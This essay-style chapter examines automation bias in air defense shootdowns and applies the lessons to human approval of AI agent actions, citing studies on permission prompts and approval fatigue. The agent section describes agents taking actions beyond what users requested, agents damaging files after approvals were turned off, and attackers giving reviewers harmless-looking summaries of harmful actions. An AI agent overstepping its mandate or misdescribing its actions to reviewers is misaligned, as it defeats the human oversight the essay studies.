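In each of the four shootdowns described so far, somebody had a chance before the missile hit to question what the equipment or a colleague reported. Psychologists often explain the failure to do so as automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. People make a commission error when they act on a machine's wrong advice, such as when an operator fires on a friendly jet because the computer labeled it a missile. They make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, such as when a pilot misses a failing engine because no warning light came on.

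Air defense has become a standard example of automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy incidents as one of its three case studies. But most measurements of the bias come from students and survey participants doing simulated tasks, and they explain some of the shootdowns much better than others.

### An aid that was usually right

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in 80 students using a basic flight simulator. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Each student made eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. These events happened 100 times in all.

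Half the students had only the map and gauges. The others also had a computerized aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction on six others.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
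| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' overall scores, but they missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The aid was right on 88 events out of 100 and students using it were right on 88.7, so the students added almost nothing as a check on the aid.

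They made these mistakes even though they did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They could have checked any instruction by glancing at a gauge, but they followed the wrong ones 65% of the time.

Competition for attention probably explains part of this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that people become complacent about an automated task when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. Keeping the joystick on target was such a task. But if the students had simply moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, those with the aid should have tracked the target better than those without it. They did not, and they found the work no easier.

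Feeling less responsible may also lead operators to accept the machine's answer. Students who said the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation was especially strong (0.66) for following wrong instructions. But they were asked about this after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had just done.

### A second person, a warning and a lesson

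Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Some flew alone and others in pairs. Some received the usual briefing, some were told they must verify every instruction, and some learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

Pairs made as many errors as people working alone, and the word on the screen had no measurable effect. Students with the usual briefing followed an average of 3.8 of the six wrong instructions. Those who had to verify followed 3.3, which was not a reliable improvement. Only the lesson about the errors clearly reduced the average, to 2.6. None of the measures reduced the number of missed events.

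This difference makes sense because a wrong instruction gives a person something specific to check at a particular moment, while an event the aid misses gives no cue. To catch a missed event, a person has to keep watching every gauge as if the aid did not exist, which removes much of the reason for having one.

The result for pairs is less discouraging than it sounds, because the researchers also gave the second student 75 multiplication problems to do at the same time. A partner whose only task was to check the aid might have caught more errors. In real control rooms, though, the people who could check often have other work too, as they did on the Vincennes, where someone might otherwise have checked the altitude.

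Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people careful, or careful people may tend to feel accountable.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

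*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to air defense in an online experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

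Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it about right. The results followed this pattern, although the least knowledgeable participants distrusted AI only slightly. The evidence is weakest for the most knowledgeable group, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. A high score for "AI background" therefore mostly reflected experience and familiarity.

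*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later used the same task in a rare study of people in military training. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. The cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of the easier trials and the public in 9.0%.

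These percentages understate the problem because they also count trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the researchers' adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Military education may account for some of this difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, about what guessing would produce. A person who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. (Practice scores did not predict over-reliance in the researchers' model, which is some evidence against this explanation.)

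Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% is probably inflated. The researchers counted anyone who kept their answer as rejecting correct advice, and judging by the number of trials, this appears to include people who had been right from the start. About 44% of the cadets' 2,360 trials came with AI advice, and half of those were easy, which makes roughly 519 easy trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it cannot have left out many trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed.

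The experiment also tested only commission errors, because cadets could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation. It therefore cannot show whether they would notice a problem that the machine did not report.

In a result more useful for understanding Patriot, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told that testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference to the public. It had no bearing on whether the advice in this experiment was right, although giving more weight to a well-tested system is generally sensible. Soldiers who respond to such descriptions depend on their superiors to describe the system accurately.

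### What the Army had taught Patriot crews

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory what had made the previous year's two Patriot shootdowns possible. He worried about what he called the operators' "absolute trust in automation". His email described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and fall on what they called the Patriot Vigilance project, reading the inquiry files, interviewing people and watching crews train.

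Vane's email describes a real difficulty. Watching a screen for hours while nothing unusual happens is hard mental work, and people do it badly. Operators who only monitor a system also become less familiar with how it behaves, so they take longer to notice a fault and work out what to do about it. Over the years they can lose the skill to do the job themselves. Hawley argues that simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations in which people most need that skill are the hardest to reproduce. The students in Skitka's experiments missed events during eight-minute flights, so Patriot crews are unlikely to stay alert through a whole shift.

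But the project concluded that the main causes were earlier choices about design and training. Patriot's designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. They paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train operators for them. As upgrades added more automation over 25 years, the operators' job gradually changed from controlling the system to supervising it, but the Army kept training and testing them much as before.

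Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Afterward, according to Hawley, Army culture stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training didn't cover the known classification faults, so crews had little reason to doubt this advice. The Army also shortened training and lowered the experience level of crews, and it tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions.

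Training consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills". Crews practiced air battles much as they practiced setting up the equipment, and evaluators passed them if they followed the steps correctly. They could therefore consider themselves ready for combat without ever having had to decide whether the computer was wrong. The board thought Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". In Hawley's view, a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if somebody is at the console.

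### How far back the blame should go

Hawley concludes that concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had created the conditions for the shootdowns years earlier, and that the operators largely did as the Army had taught them. The best evidence is that different operators made the same kinds of errors when the Army tested its new software around 2006. Replacing the operators should have ended the errors if a few careless people had caused them. The test crew had completed its training events without reaching the required level of performance.

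Hawley had also predicted the problem. A member of the Army's investigating team told him that his 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (Operation Iraqi Freedom, the 2003 war). A prediction is much less open to hindsight bias than an explanation made afterward. However, Hawley himself reported this remark, and he admits that his field can predict what kinds of errors will happen but not how many or when.

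By Riggs's account, Alpha Battery checked the flight data and spared the second F/A-18 in April 2003. Its officers belonged to the same battalion as the crews that shot down Nathan White, which suggests that upstream causes alone don't explain why operators accept the machine's answer. Alpha's officers had more time, but they also chose to use it to check. The Army's training made such checks less likely, but still possible.

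Skitka's results also suggest that telling crews about the faults would not have been enough. The students knew their aid made mistakes and could check it against perfectly reliable gauges, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Even the lesson about automation bias removed only a third of those errors. Hawley wanted more demanding training, in which crews would practice on "tough cases" until they learned when to trust the system. That seems a better remedy than a warning, though neither experiment tested it.

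This affects whether "automation bias" is the right term for what happened. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an organization's procedures require operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is the decision of senior leaders, and the operators need not be biased at all. Hawley uses the term for the Patriot crews but traces the bias to the institution. Both therefore look to the organization for a remedy. An organization that treats the bias as a personal failing will probably replace or retrain the operators and leave the procedures unchanged.

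### When the machine was right

The term has a further weakness, because in some of the shootdowns people did not accept a wrong answer from a machine.

| Shootdown | What the equipment indicated | What people did | Does automation bias fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A wrong missile label | Fired at it | Yes, although the crew had few ways to check |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A false missile track | Believed the track and made the launchers ready | Partly, since the director apparently did not mean to fire |
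| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A correct, rising altitude | Reported a descent | Mostly not |
| F/A-18, 2024 | "Unknown", with friendly replies missing | Decided it was a cruise missile | Partly, since the crew believed the IFF equipment was working |

The Vincennes is the hardest case to fit. Kahn and colleagues cite it as an example of algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from a machine. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew overruled it, but the Navy's investigation does not support this. Aegis recorded only a type of code that military aircraft also used, and an operator labeled the aircraft, so there was no machine identification for the crew to reject. Nobody decided that the displayed altitude was wrong, either.

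One part of the case does resemble automation bias. The identification supervisor accepted a military code from his manual IFF unit without checking which distance the unit was set to. But the code was a genuine reply from another aircraft, so more skepticism about the equipment would have helped him only if he had known which setting to check.

Expectation explains more of what the crew did. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots, when describing their decisions afterward, were likely to "remember" signs they had expected to see but that had never appeared. This makes it more believable that trained people could report a descent while the display showed a climb. The finding supports the expectation explanation only in part, because the pilots' mistakes were in memory, while the Vincennes coordinator was reporting a descent before the ship fired its missiles. The finding is also a reason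 to be careful with the crew's later recollections of altitude and speed.

Teaching operators to doubt the computer might have saved the Tornado. But on the Vincennes, the computer's altitude reading for the aircraft was the best evidence available, and the crew might have held fire if they had trusted it more.

### How people approve what AI agents do

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act, much like Patriot in semi-automatic mode. Users can also turn off these prompts and interrupt the agent if they see a problem, which is closer to automatic mode. Most of the evidence on how people use this control comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

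Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An attentive user would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work, so they are willing to say no. But we would expect them to reject plans more often than commands anyway, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted.

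To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

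Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was replacing most prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. The decline over a session may partly reflect which testers remained in the count, since those who click through prompts without reading reach the fiftieth sooner. Even so, the 13.6% figure would have to be a very large underestimate for the prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

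People did better in a smaller study with different conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided whether to approve each action individually. Others first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

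People who wrote rules meant to give them more control blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, while Yan's comparison implies that people who approved each action blocked about 60%. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they usually said yes when asked. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

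The 60% is far higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, and the base rate may be one reason. Yan's participants saw an unrequested action more than a third of the time, so they were often reminded that the agent could overstep. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones, which is closer to both real use and air defense. The studies also differ in other ways, including the kind of action and how the prompt described it, so the comparison is only suggestive.

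People who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Many people call this problem approval fatigue. The AI company Perplexity named it as a core weakness in a submission to the US government, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that software should not treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, because the user may just be tired.

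Fatigue does not fully explain why operators accept the machine's answer. In Yan's study, people who wrote rules saw about 11 prompts each, while people who approved every action saw 18, yet the rule-writers approved more of the unrequested actions. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with any dangerous actions. Yan compared whole designs, so the reason is uncertain, but fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions about those that remain.

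### What changes with experience

Experienced users give agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

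Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, and it would be a better use of attention than approving everything. But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are catching dangerous actions. When Anthropic's model classified the reasons for interrupting, the most common was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). In these cases, users were mostly trying to get work done. Users who no longer approve each step also have to interrupt if they want to change anything, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if users were no more watchful.

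People also supervise less closely where mistakes are harder to spot. When customers used Anthropic's models through its programming interface, 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may take on harder work. Anthropic had a model classify the activity and could see only what its own customers did there, so the figures would not include reviews that happened elsewhere.

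Turning off approvals has sometimes caused damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Some users said the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. The analysis covered only reports of trouble, so it cannot show how often people turned off approvals without problems.

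### Whether explanations and warnings help

Some prompts are hard to judge even for a careful reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 31 of the file-damage reports, the prompt displayed a command without making its effects clear. A request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. The Patriot operator had a similar difficulty with a bare "missile" label, which also didn't include the information needed to question it.

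Describing more clearly what a command would change, and whether the user could undo it, should help with prompts like these, but it would do less for people who have stopped reading. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved planted commands that were already clearly dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which found that explanations can even increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The methods that worked best made people check the answer for themselves.

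Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to wear reviewers down with requests or give them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A reviewer who read only the summary would be relying on the attacker's description of the action.

Another approach is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less careful with every request, and finds that sending that person everything can be less safe than sending a selection. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. Suppose people refuse 17% of dangerous commands when they see few prompts and 5% when they see many, and that the number of prompts causes the whole difference. A filter that kept the refusal rate at 17% would then need to pass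 on only 29% of the dangerous commands to stop as many as sending everything would, because 17% of 29% is about 5%. Even with a perfect filter, though, the reviewer would still approve 83% of the dangerous commands.

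## What time pressure does to checking

Some crews that shot down the wrong aircraft had no time to check, which is the usual defense, but others had longer than a useful check would have taken. Some of the deadlines also came from training and orders, even though the target's speed would have allowed a longer wait.

### One minute or ten seconds

According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to engage. But Hawley, who read the Army's inquiry files, puts the time at less than ten seconds.

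The two figures may cover different intervals, since neither has a stated start or end point. The British figure of one minute could run from the first missile symbol to the last useful moment to fire, while Hawley's ten seconds could cover only the time left after the IFF query failed. Hawley also gives his figure as an example of decision times against ballistic missiles, although the computer had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. He may have confused the Tornado shootdown with that of the F/A-18 ten days later.

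The distance fits the British figure better. According to The Times, the Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery when the Patriot missile hit it. At 500 knots, it would have needed more than a minute and a half to reach the crew.

The difference matters because, as the British Board found, a delay would probably have led the computer to reclassify the Tornado by itself. The Board did not say how long a delay was needed. A 20-second delay, for example, would have been possible within a minute but not within ten seconds.

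### Flight 752

Early on January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops. It expected a counterattack, so it put its air defenses on high alert and moved mobile missile units to positions around Tehran, but it left the city's airspace open. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's main international airport at 6:12 a.m. About three minutes later, a Tor unit of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's military, fired two missiles at it. All 176 people aboard died.

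*PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), by the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran, describes four errors. After the Tor unit moved, nobody realigned its direction system with north. The operator's message to his coordination center did not get through. He then mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without permission.

The misalignment was 107 degrees according to this report and 105 according to Iran's final 2021 report. The airliner was approaching from the airport, which was to the southeast, but on the operator's screen it seemed to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

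Canada, which lost 55 citizens, made its own study using public and classified information. Canada’s Forensic Examination and Assessment Team's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* gives this timeline, based largely on Iran's final report:

| Tehran time | Event | Seconds after detection |
|---|---|---|
| 6:13:56 | The operator detects the airliner | 0 |
| 6:14:19 | He reportedly tries to contact the coordination center | 23 |
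| 6:14:39 | He fires the first missile | 43 |
| 6:14:56 | The first missile explodes near the aircraft | 60 |
| 6:15:09 | He fires the second missile | 73 |

Three days later, the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace commander, Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the operator had "10 seconds to decide" and chose wrongly. But the operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft and 20 seconds after his reported message. Hajizadeh may have meant only the last part of the decision, as Hawley may have in the Tornado case.

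The operator had several ways to question what he saw. A misaligned radar shows the wrong direction, but it does not change a target's displayed speed or make a climbing aircraft appear to descend. However, the Canadian team's experts did not know how precisely this unit displayed altitude. Tor units can also carry a camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights, although background light near the horizon could have hidden them. An IFF query might have failed because Russian military equipment and civilian transponders can use different radio bands.

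The simplest safeguard, which needed no extra information, was Iran's rule that an operator who could not reach the coordination center was not allowed to fire. The operator apparently waited 20 seconds for an answer and then made the decision himself. Under such a rule, an enemy who jams the radio can stop a unit from defending itself, so militaries often delegate authority to lower levels during an alert. The Canadian team thought Iran had probably done this too, but that it was very unlikely to have let the operator fire without his command's approval.

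### The second missile

Many air defense crews fire two missiles and then check the result. This operator fired one, saw that the target was still flying, and fired another. His check could show whether he had destroyed the target but not whether it was hostile, so it led him to repeat the mistake.

He also had time to reconsider after the second launch. Missile experts told Canada's Forensic Examination and Assessment Team that he could probably have stopped the missile from hitting the aircraft by cutting off its radar guidance at any point before impact. Iran's investigators could not determine what the second missile did. The Canadian team thought video footage showed it exploding, but could not tell how much damage it caused.

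The second launch suggests that the first was not urgent, because the airliner was still within reach 30 seconds later. The operator could probably have used those 30 seconds to call the center again and still have had one shot left. Against a real cruise missile, though, giving up the second shot could have been dangerous.

### Where Iran and Canada disagree

Canada and Iran agree that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target. Canada found no evidence that anyone planned or ordered the shootdown, and nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without permission. Their main dispute about the equipment is how long the misaligned radar had been operating.

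Iran says the unit moved 100 meters at 4:54 a.m., lost its alignment, and stayed on standby until 6:07. The Canadian team doubted this, because Iran had its air defenses on high alert and such a short move doesn't normally require realignment. The team thought the unit had probably been operating for most of the six hours since it arrived.

If Iran is right, the crew had about seven minutes to notice the fault before Flight 752 appeared. No other airliner had left the airport since 5:39, so Flight 752 would have been the first departure the misaligned radar could show. If the unit was instead operating throughout, four earlier departures after the move would also have appeared in the wrong place, or nine if the fault dated from the unit's arrival around midnight. A command center with an accurate picture could then have noticed the difference and corrected the fault long before anyone had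 to decide whether to fire.

The governments also disagree about the failed message. Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had blocked it. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and could not confirm that the operator had tried to send a message. It argued that a communications failure should have affected other units too.

Iran and Canada disagree most broadly about responsibility. Iran's final report concentrates on the operator and treats the military's wider role as outside its scope. It defends the decision to keep the airspace open and says the military reassessed the risk after the shootdown and still considered the flight safe. Canada blames the military command for failing to supervise the unit, and senior officials for letting airliners fly near air defenses on high alert.

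Canada was seeking reparations, and outsiders cannot check its classified evidence. Its doubts about the standby period are expert judgment, with no recording to support them. But Iran denied for three days that it had shot down the aircraft, and it has not given Canada access to the Tor unit's recorders, which might settle the question. Iran's own account also partly supports Canada's case against the command, because the military had cleared Flight 752 for departure 18 minutes before the operator detected it. Neither government has shown whether news of the clearance reached his unit.

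### How long a check would have taken

The check times below are rough estimates, since nobody measured them.

| Shootdown | Time available | A check that might have helped | Likely time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Compare two altitude readings | Several seconds |
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute, or under 10 seconds | Wait for the flight path to change | Unknown |
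| F/A-18, 2003 | Seconds after the launchers became ready | Look up the track's speed | A few seconds |
| Flight 752, 2020 | 43 seconds before the first launch | Call the center again, or watch the altitude | Several seconds, if the equipment worked |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Not public for the first launch; 92 seconds between launches | Ask the carrier whether every jet had landed | Perhaps under a minute |

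The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is the clearest case of too little time, but even there the crew could have looked up the speed before readying the launchers. The Vincennes's captain had plenty of time but spent most of it on the gunboats, so more time might not have helped unless someone had been free to use it.

### Deadlines from physics and from habit

Physics sets the last useful moment to fire at each target, and Patriot's computer calculates it. Against a ballistic missile, that moment may come within seconds. No training or rule can provide more time, but a radar that detects the missile sooner can.

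Other deadlines come from doctrine. The Ministry of Defence summary lists Patriot's doctrine of engaging early as a contributing factor in the Tornado's loss. A crew following that doctrine will fire well before the last useful moment. The 20-mile line at which the Vincennes's captain had planned to fire was also a choice, since he let the airliner cross it and waited about two more minutes.

Operators can use spare time only if they know they have it. Navy researchers designed a display that showed the earliest and latest moments at which each defensive action would work, with a pointer for the target's current distance. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) describes the display as a way to manage many tasks at once. The display would also help a captain see whether he had to fire immediately or could wait for another altitude reading.

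Agent pipelines also have both kinds of deadline. If an intruder is copying a database, the response agent's real deadline depends on how much data remains and how fast the network can carry it. A rule that the agent acts after five minutes without an objection sets a deadline that somebody chose. The agent may also not know whether a reviewer saw the request and had no objection or never received it, and waiting longer would not tell it.

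### The Navy's experiments on stress

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, trace the program to two opposite mistakes. The Vincennes fired on a harmless aircraft. In 1987, the captain of the frigate USS Stark held fire on an aircraft he did not consider a threat, and it attacked his ship and killed sailors. Teaching every crew to wait longer would have made mistakes like the Stark's more likely.

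In the first experiments, experienced Navy officers handled many ambiguous tracks in a simulated control room. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending, and connected past events with the wrong track. Some also kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information.

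These errors closely resemble those on the Vincennes. But the simulations combined time pressure with heavy workloads and ambiguous information, so they cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers also knew about the Vincennes and may have been especially alert to similar errors.

Most of the recorded errors were failures to act, including failures to defend the ship. Pressure therefore made officers miss things they needed to do, as well as fire too quickly.

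In the study, officers assessed a situation mainly by matching it to something they had seen before. Matching accounted for 87% of the exchanges of information involved in assessment, and building a new explanation accounted for 12%. Matching is fast and usually works well for experts, but an airliner or a returning jet can also match the pattern of an attack.

The researchers then tested a new set of displays on eight expert teams. Each team worked through four scenarios, two with the displays and two without. One display plotted an aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so officers did not have to remember earlier readings. Another listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment, along with the assumptions behind it.

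Teams with the displays identified significantly more of the important tracks early and midway through the scenarios, took more of the required defensive actions in time, and exchanged fewer messages. By the end, teams without the displays had caught up in identifying the important tracks. The displays made no measurable difference to how many tracks the teams warned or targeted with radar.

This is good evidence that better displays can save time, but weaker evidence that they prevent mistaken engagements, because the reported results do not include how often teams fired on friendly or neutral aircraft. Officers rated the list of evidence highly for avoiding such mistakes, but it helped most when they had time to read it. For quick decisions, they mostly used the simpler displays. Morrison and colleagues also tested the displays as a set, so they could not measure what each one contributed.

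### When waiting is worth the risk

Waiting helps if it exposes a mistake, and it costs lives if a real missile gets through as a result. Suppose that:

- p is the chance that the target is hostile
- r is the chance that waiting exposes the mistake if it is not
- q is the added chance that waiting lets a real missile through
- F is the number of people aboard a friendly or civilian aircraft
- D is the number of people a missile would kill

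On average, waiting saves lives if:

(1 − p) × r × F > p × q × D

Suppose a crew thinks a target is equally likely to be a missile or a two-seat friendly jet. If it is a jet, waiting 20 seconds has a 60% chance of revealing the mistake. If it is a missile, waiting adds a 10% chance that it will get through and kill ten people. Waiting therefore saves an expected 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6 lives and loses an expected 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5, so it is slightly better than firing immediately. If waiting would certainly let the missile through, the expected loss rises to 5 lives and the crew should fire.

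If the target might instead be an airliner with 176 people aboard, and the 10% risk is unchanged, waiting would save slightly more lives than it lost even if the crew were 99% sure the target was a missile. The numbers are invented, and a missile aimed at a crowded ship could kill far more than ten people. But the example shows why crews near an international airport need stronger evidence before firing than crews in airspace without airliners.

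The calculation is less useful for a crew that is wrongly certain that the target is hostile, as the Gettysburg's crew seems to have been. Such a crew sees nothing to gain by waiting. Commanders could require even a crew that feels sure to wait briefly whenever the target is far enough away.

Such a rule would have to let crews respond in time to real attacks. A mandatory pause could have let through some of the ballistic missiles that Patriot crews stopped in 2003. An operator who waits too long may also be among the first killed, because attackers often target air defense units first, as Canada's Forensic Examination and Assessment Team notes in explaining the pressure on Tor crews.

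Adding people to a decision involves the same trade-off. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army tested a larger command center that would take over firing decisions from the two operators in each battery's shelter. Hawley thought it could be a significant improvement, but wrote that the Army first had to show that the center gave crews the extra understanding they needed for more accurate decisions, and that it could make those decisions in time.

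## Which human checks caught errors, and which did not

Adding people to a firing decision can make it safer only if someone notices the error and someone who can stop the missile listens. The table below lists the people and teams in the five main cases who were in a position to question a label. It includes Alpha Battery, which was tracking a second F/A-18 on the night Nathan White died. The entries on two operators aboard the Gettysburg and one person on its carrier come from Eyer's article for Station HYPO, and the Alpha Battery entry comes from Riggs. Eyer and Riggs both relied on unnamed sources.

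| Case | Who | What they could see | Doubted the label? | Spoke up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Identification supervisor | A military IFF code from another aircraft | Slightly | Reported a "possible F-14" | Colleagues dropped "possible" |
| Vincennes | Tactical information coordinator | A display showing a climb | No | Reported a descent | The captain heard it |
| Vincennes | Air warfare adviser | A display showing a climb | No | Passed on the report of a descent | The captain ordered the launch |
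| Vincennes | Lieutenant behind the captain | No sign of a descent | Yes | Warned of a possible airliner | The engagement continued |
| Vincennes | Captain Rogers | Mostly the gunboats | Briefly | Made the decision | Waited, then fired |
| Vincennes | Rear Admiral Less, in Bahrain | Only what the ship told him | No sign of it | Asked for warnings first | Approved the plan |
| Vincennes | Captain of USS Sides | Nearly the same data as the Vincennes | Yes | Not to the Vincennes | Watched the shootdown |
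| Vincennes | IFF specialists on the Sides | The civilian code | Yes | Too late | Recognized it as the missiles launched |
| Tornado | Patriot crew | A missile label and no IFF reply | No | Made the decision | Fired |
| Tornado | Battalion | Radio messages through another battery | Unknown | No known objection | The battery fired |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Crews of two batteries | A false missile track | No | Reported a missile | Each report strengthened the other |
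| F/A-18, 2003 | Tactical director | The batteries' reports | No sign of it | Ordered launchers to ready | The system fired |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Officers of Alpha Battery | Flight data on a second jet | Yes | Held fire themselves | The pilot survived |
| Flight 752 | Tor operator | A target in the wrong direction | Perhaps | Reportedly tried to call | Fired twice |
| Flight 752 | Coordination center | Unknown | Unknown | Reportedly never got the message | No order reached the operator |
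| Gettysburg | Operator with an IFF reply | A valid friendly reply | Unknown | No | A colleague later labeled the jet a missile |
| Gettysburg | Electronic warfare operator | The jet's radar emissions | Yes | By button, not by voice | The message got stuck |
| Gettysburg | Captain Hodges | "Unknown" tracks | No | Made the decision | Fired at two jets |
| Gettysburg | Someone on the carrier | That the jet was friendly | Yes | By radio, without persisting | No effect |
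| Gettysburg | Strike group's legal officer | Friendly symbols on a supposed missile | Presumably | Unknown | The first launch came at about that time |
| Gettysburg | Battle watch captain | Reports of possible friendly fire | Unknown | Gave no order for almost five minutes | The second launch went ahead |
| Gettysburg | Strike group's admiral | Unknown | Unknown | No | Investigators said he should have stopped the second shot |
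| Gettysburg | Someone aboard | Unknown | Yes | Yelled "abort" | The ship spared a third jet |

In seven of these rows, somebody clearly doubted the label, but this saved an aircraft in only two. In one, Alpha Battery's officers controlled their own launchers, so they didn't have to persuade anyone. In the other, the person who yelled "abort" was aboard the ship that was about to fire.

The other five doubts failed at different points. On the Vincennes, Lieutenant William Montford was standing right behind Rogers. About three minutes before the launch, he warned Rogers that the contact was "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft), according to Evans's U.S. Naval Institute article. The warning reached the right person but did not change the outcome. On the Gettysburg, the electronic warfare operator's message never got through the software.

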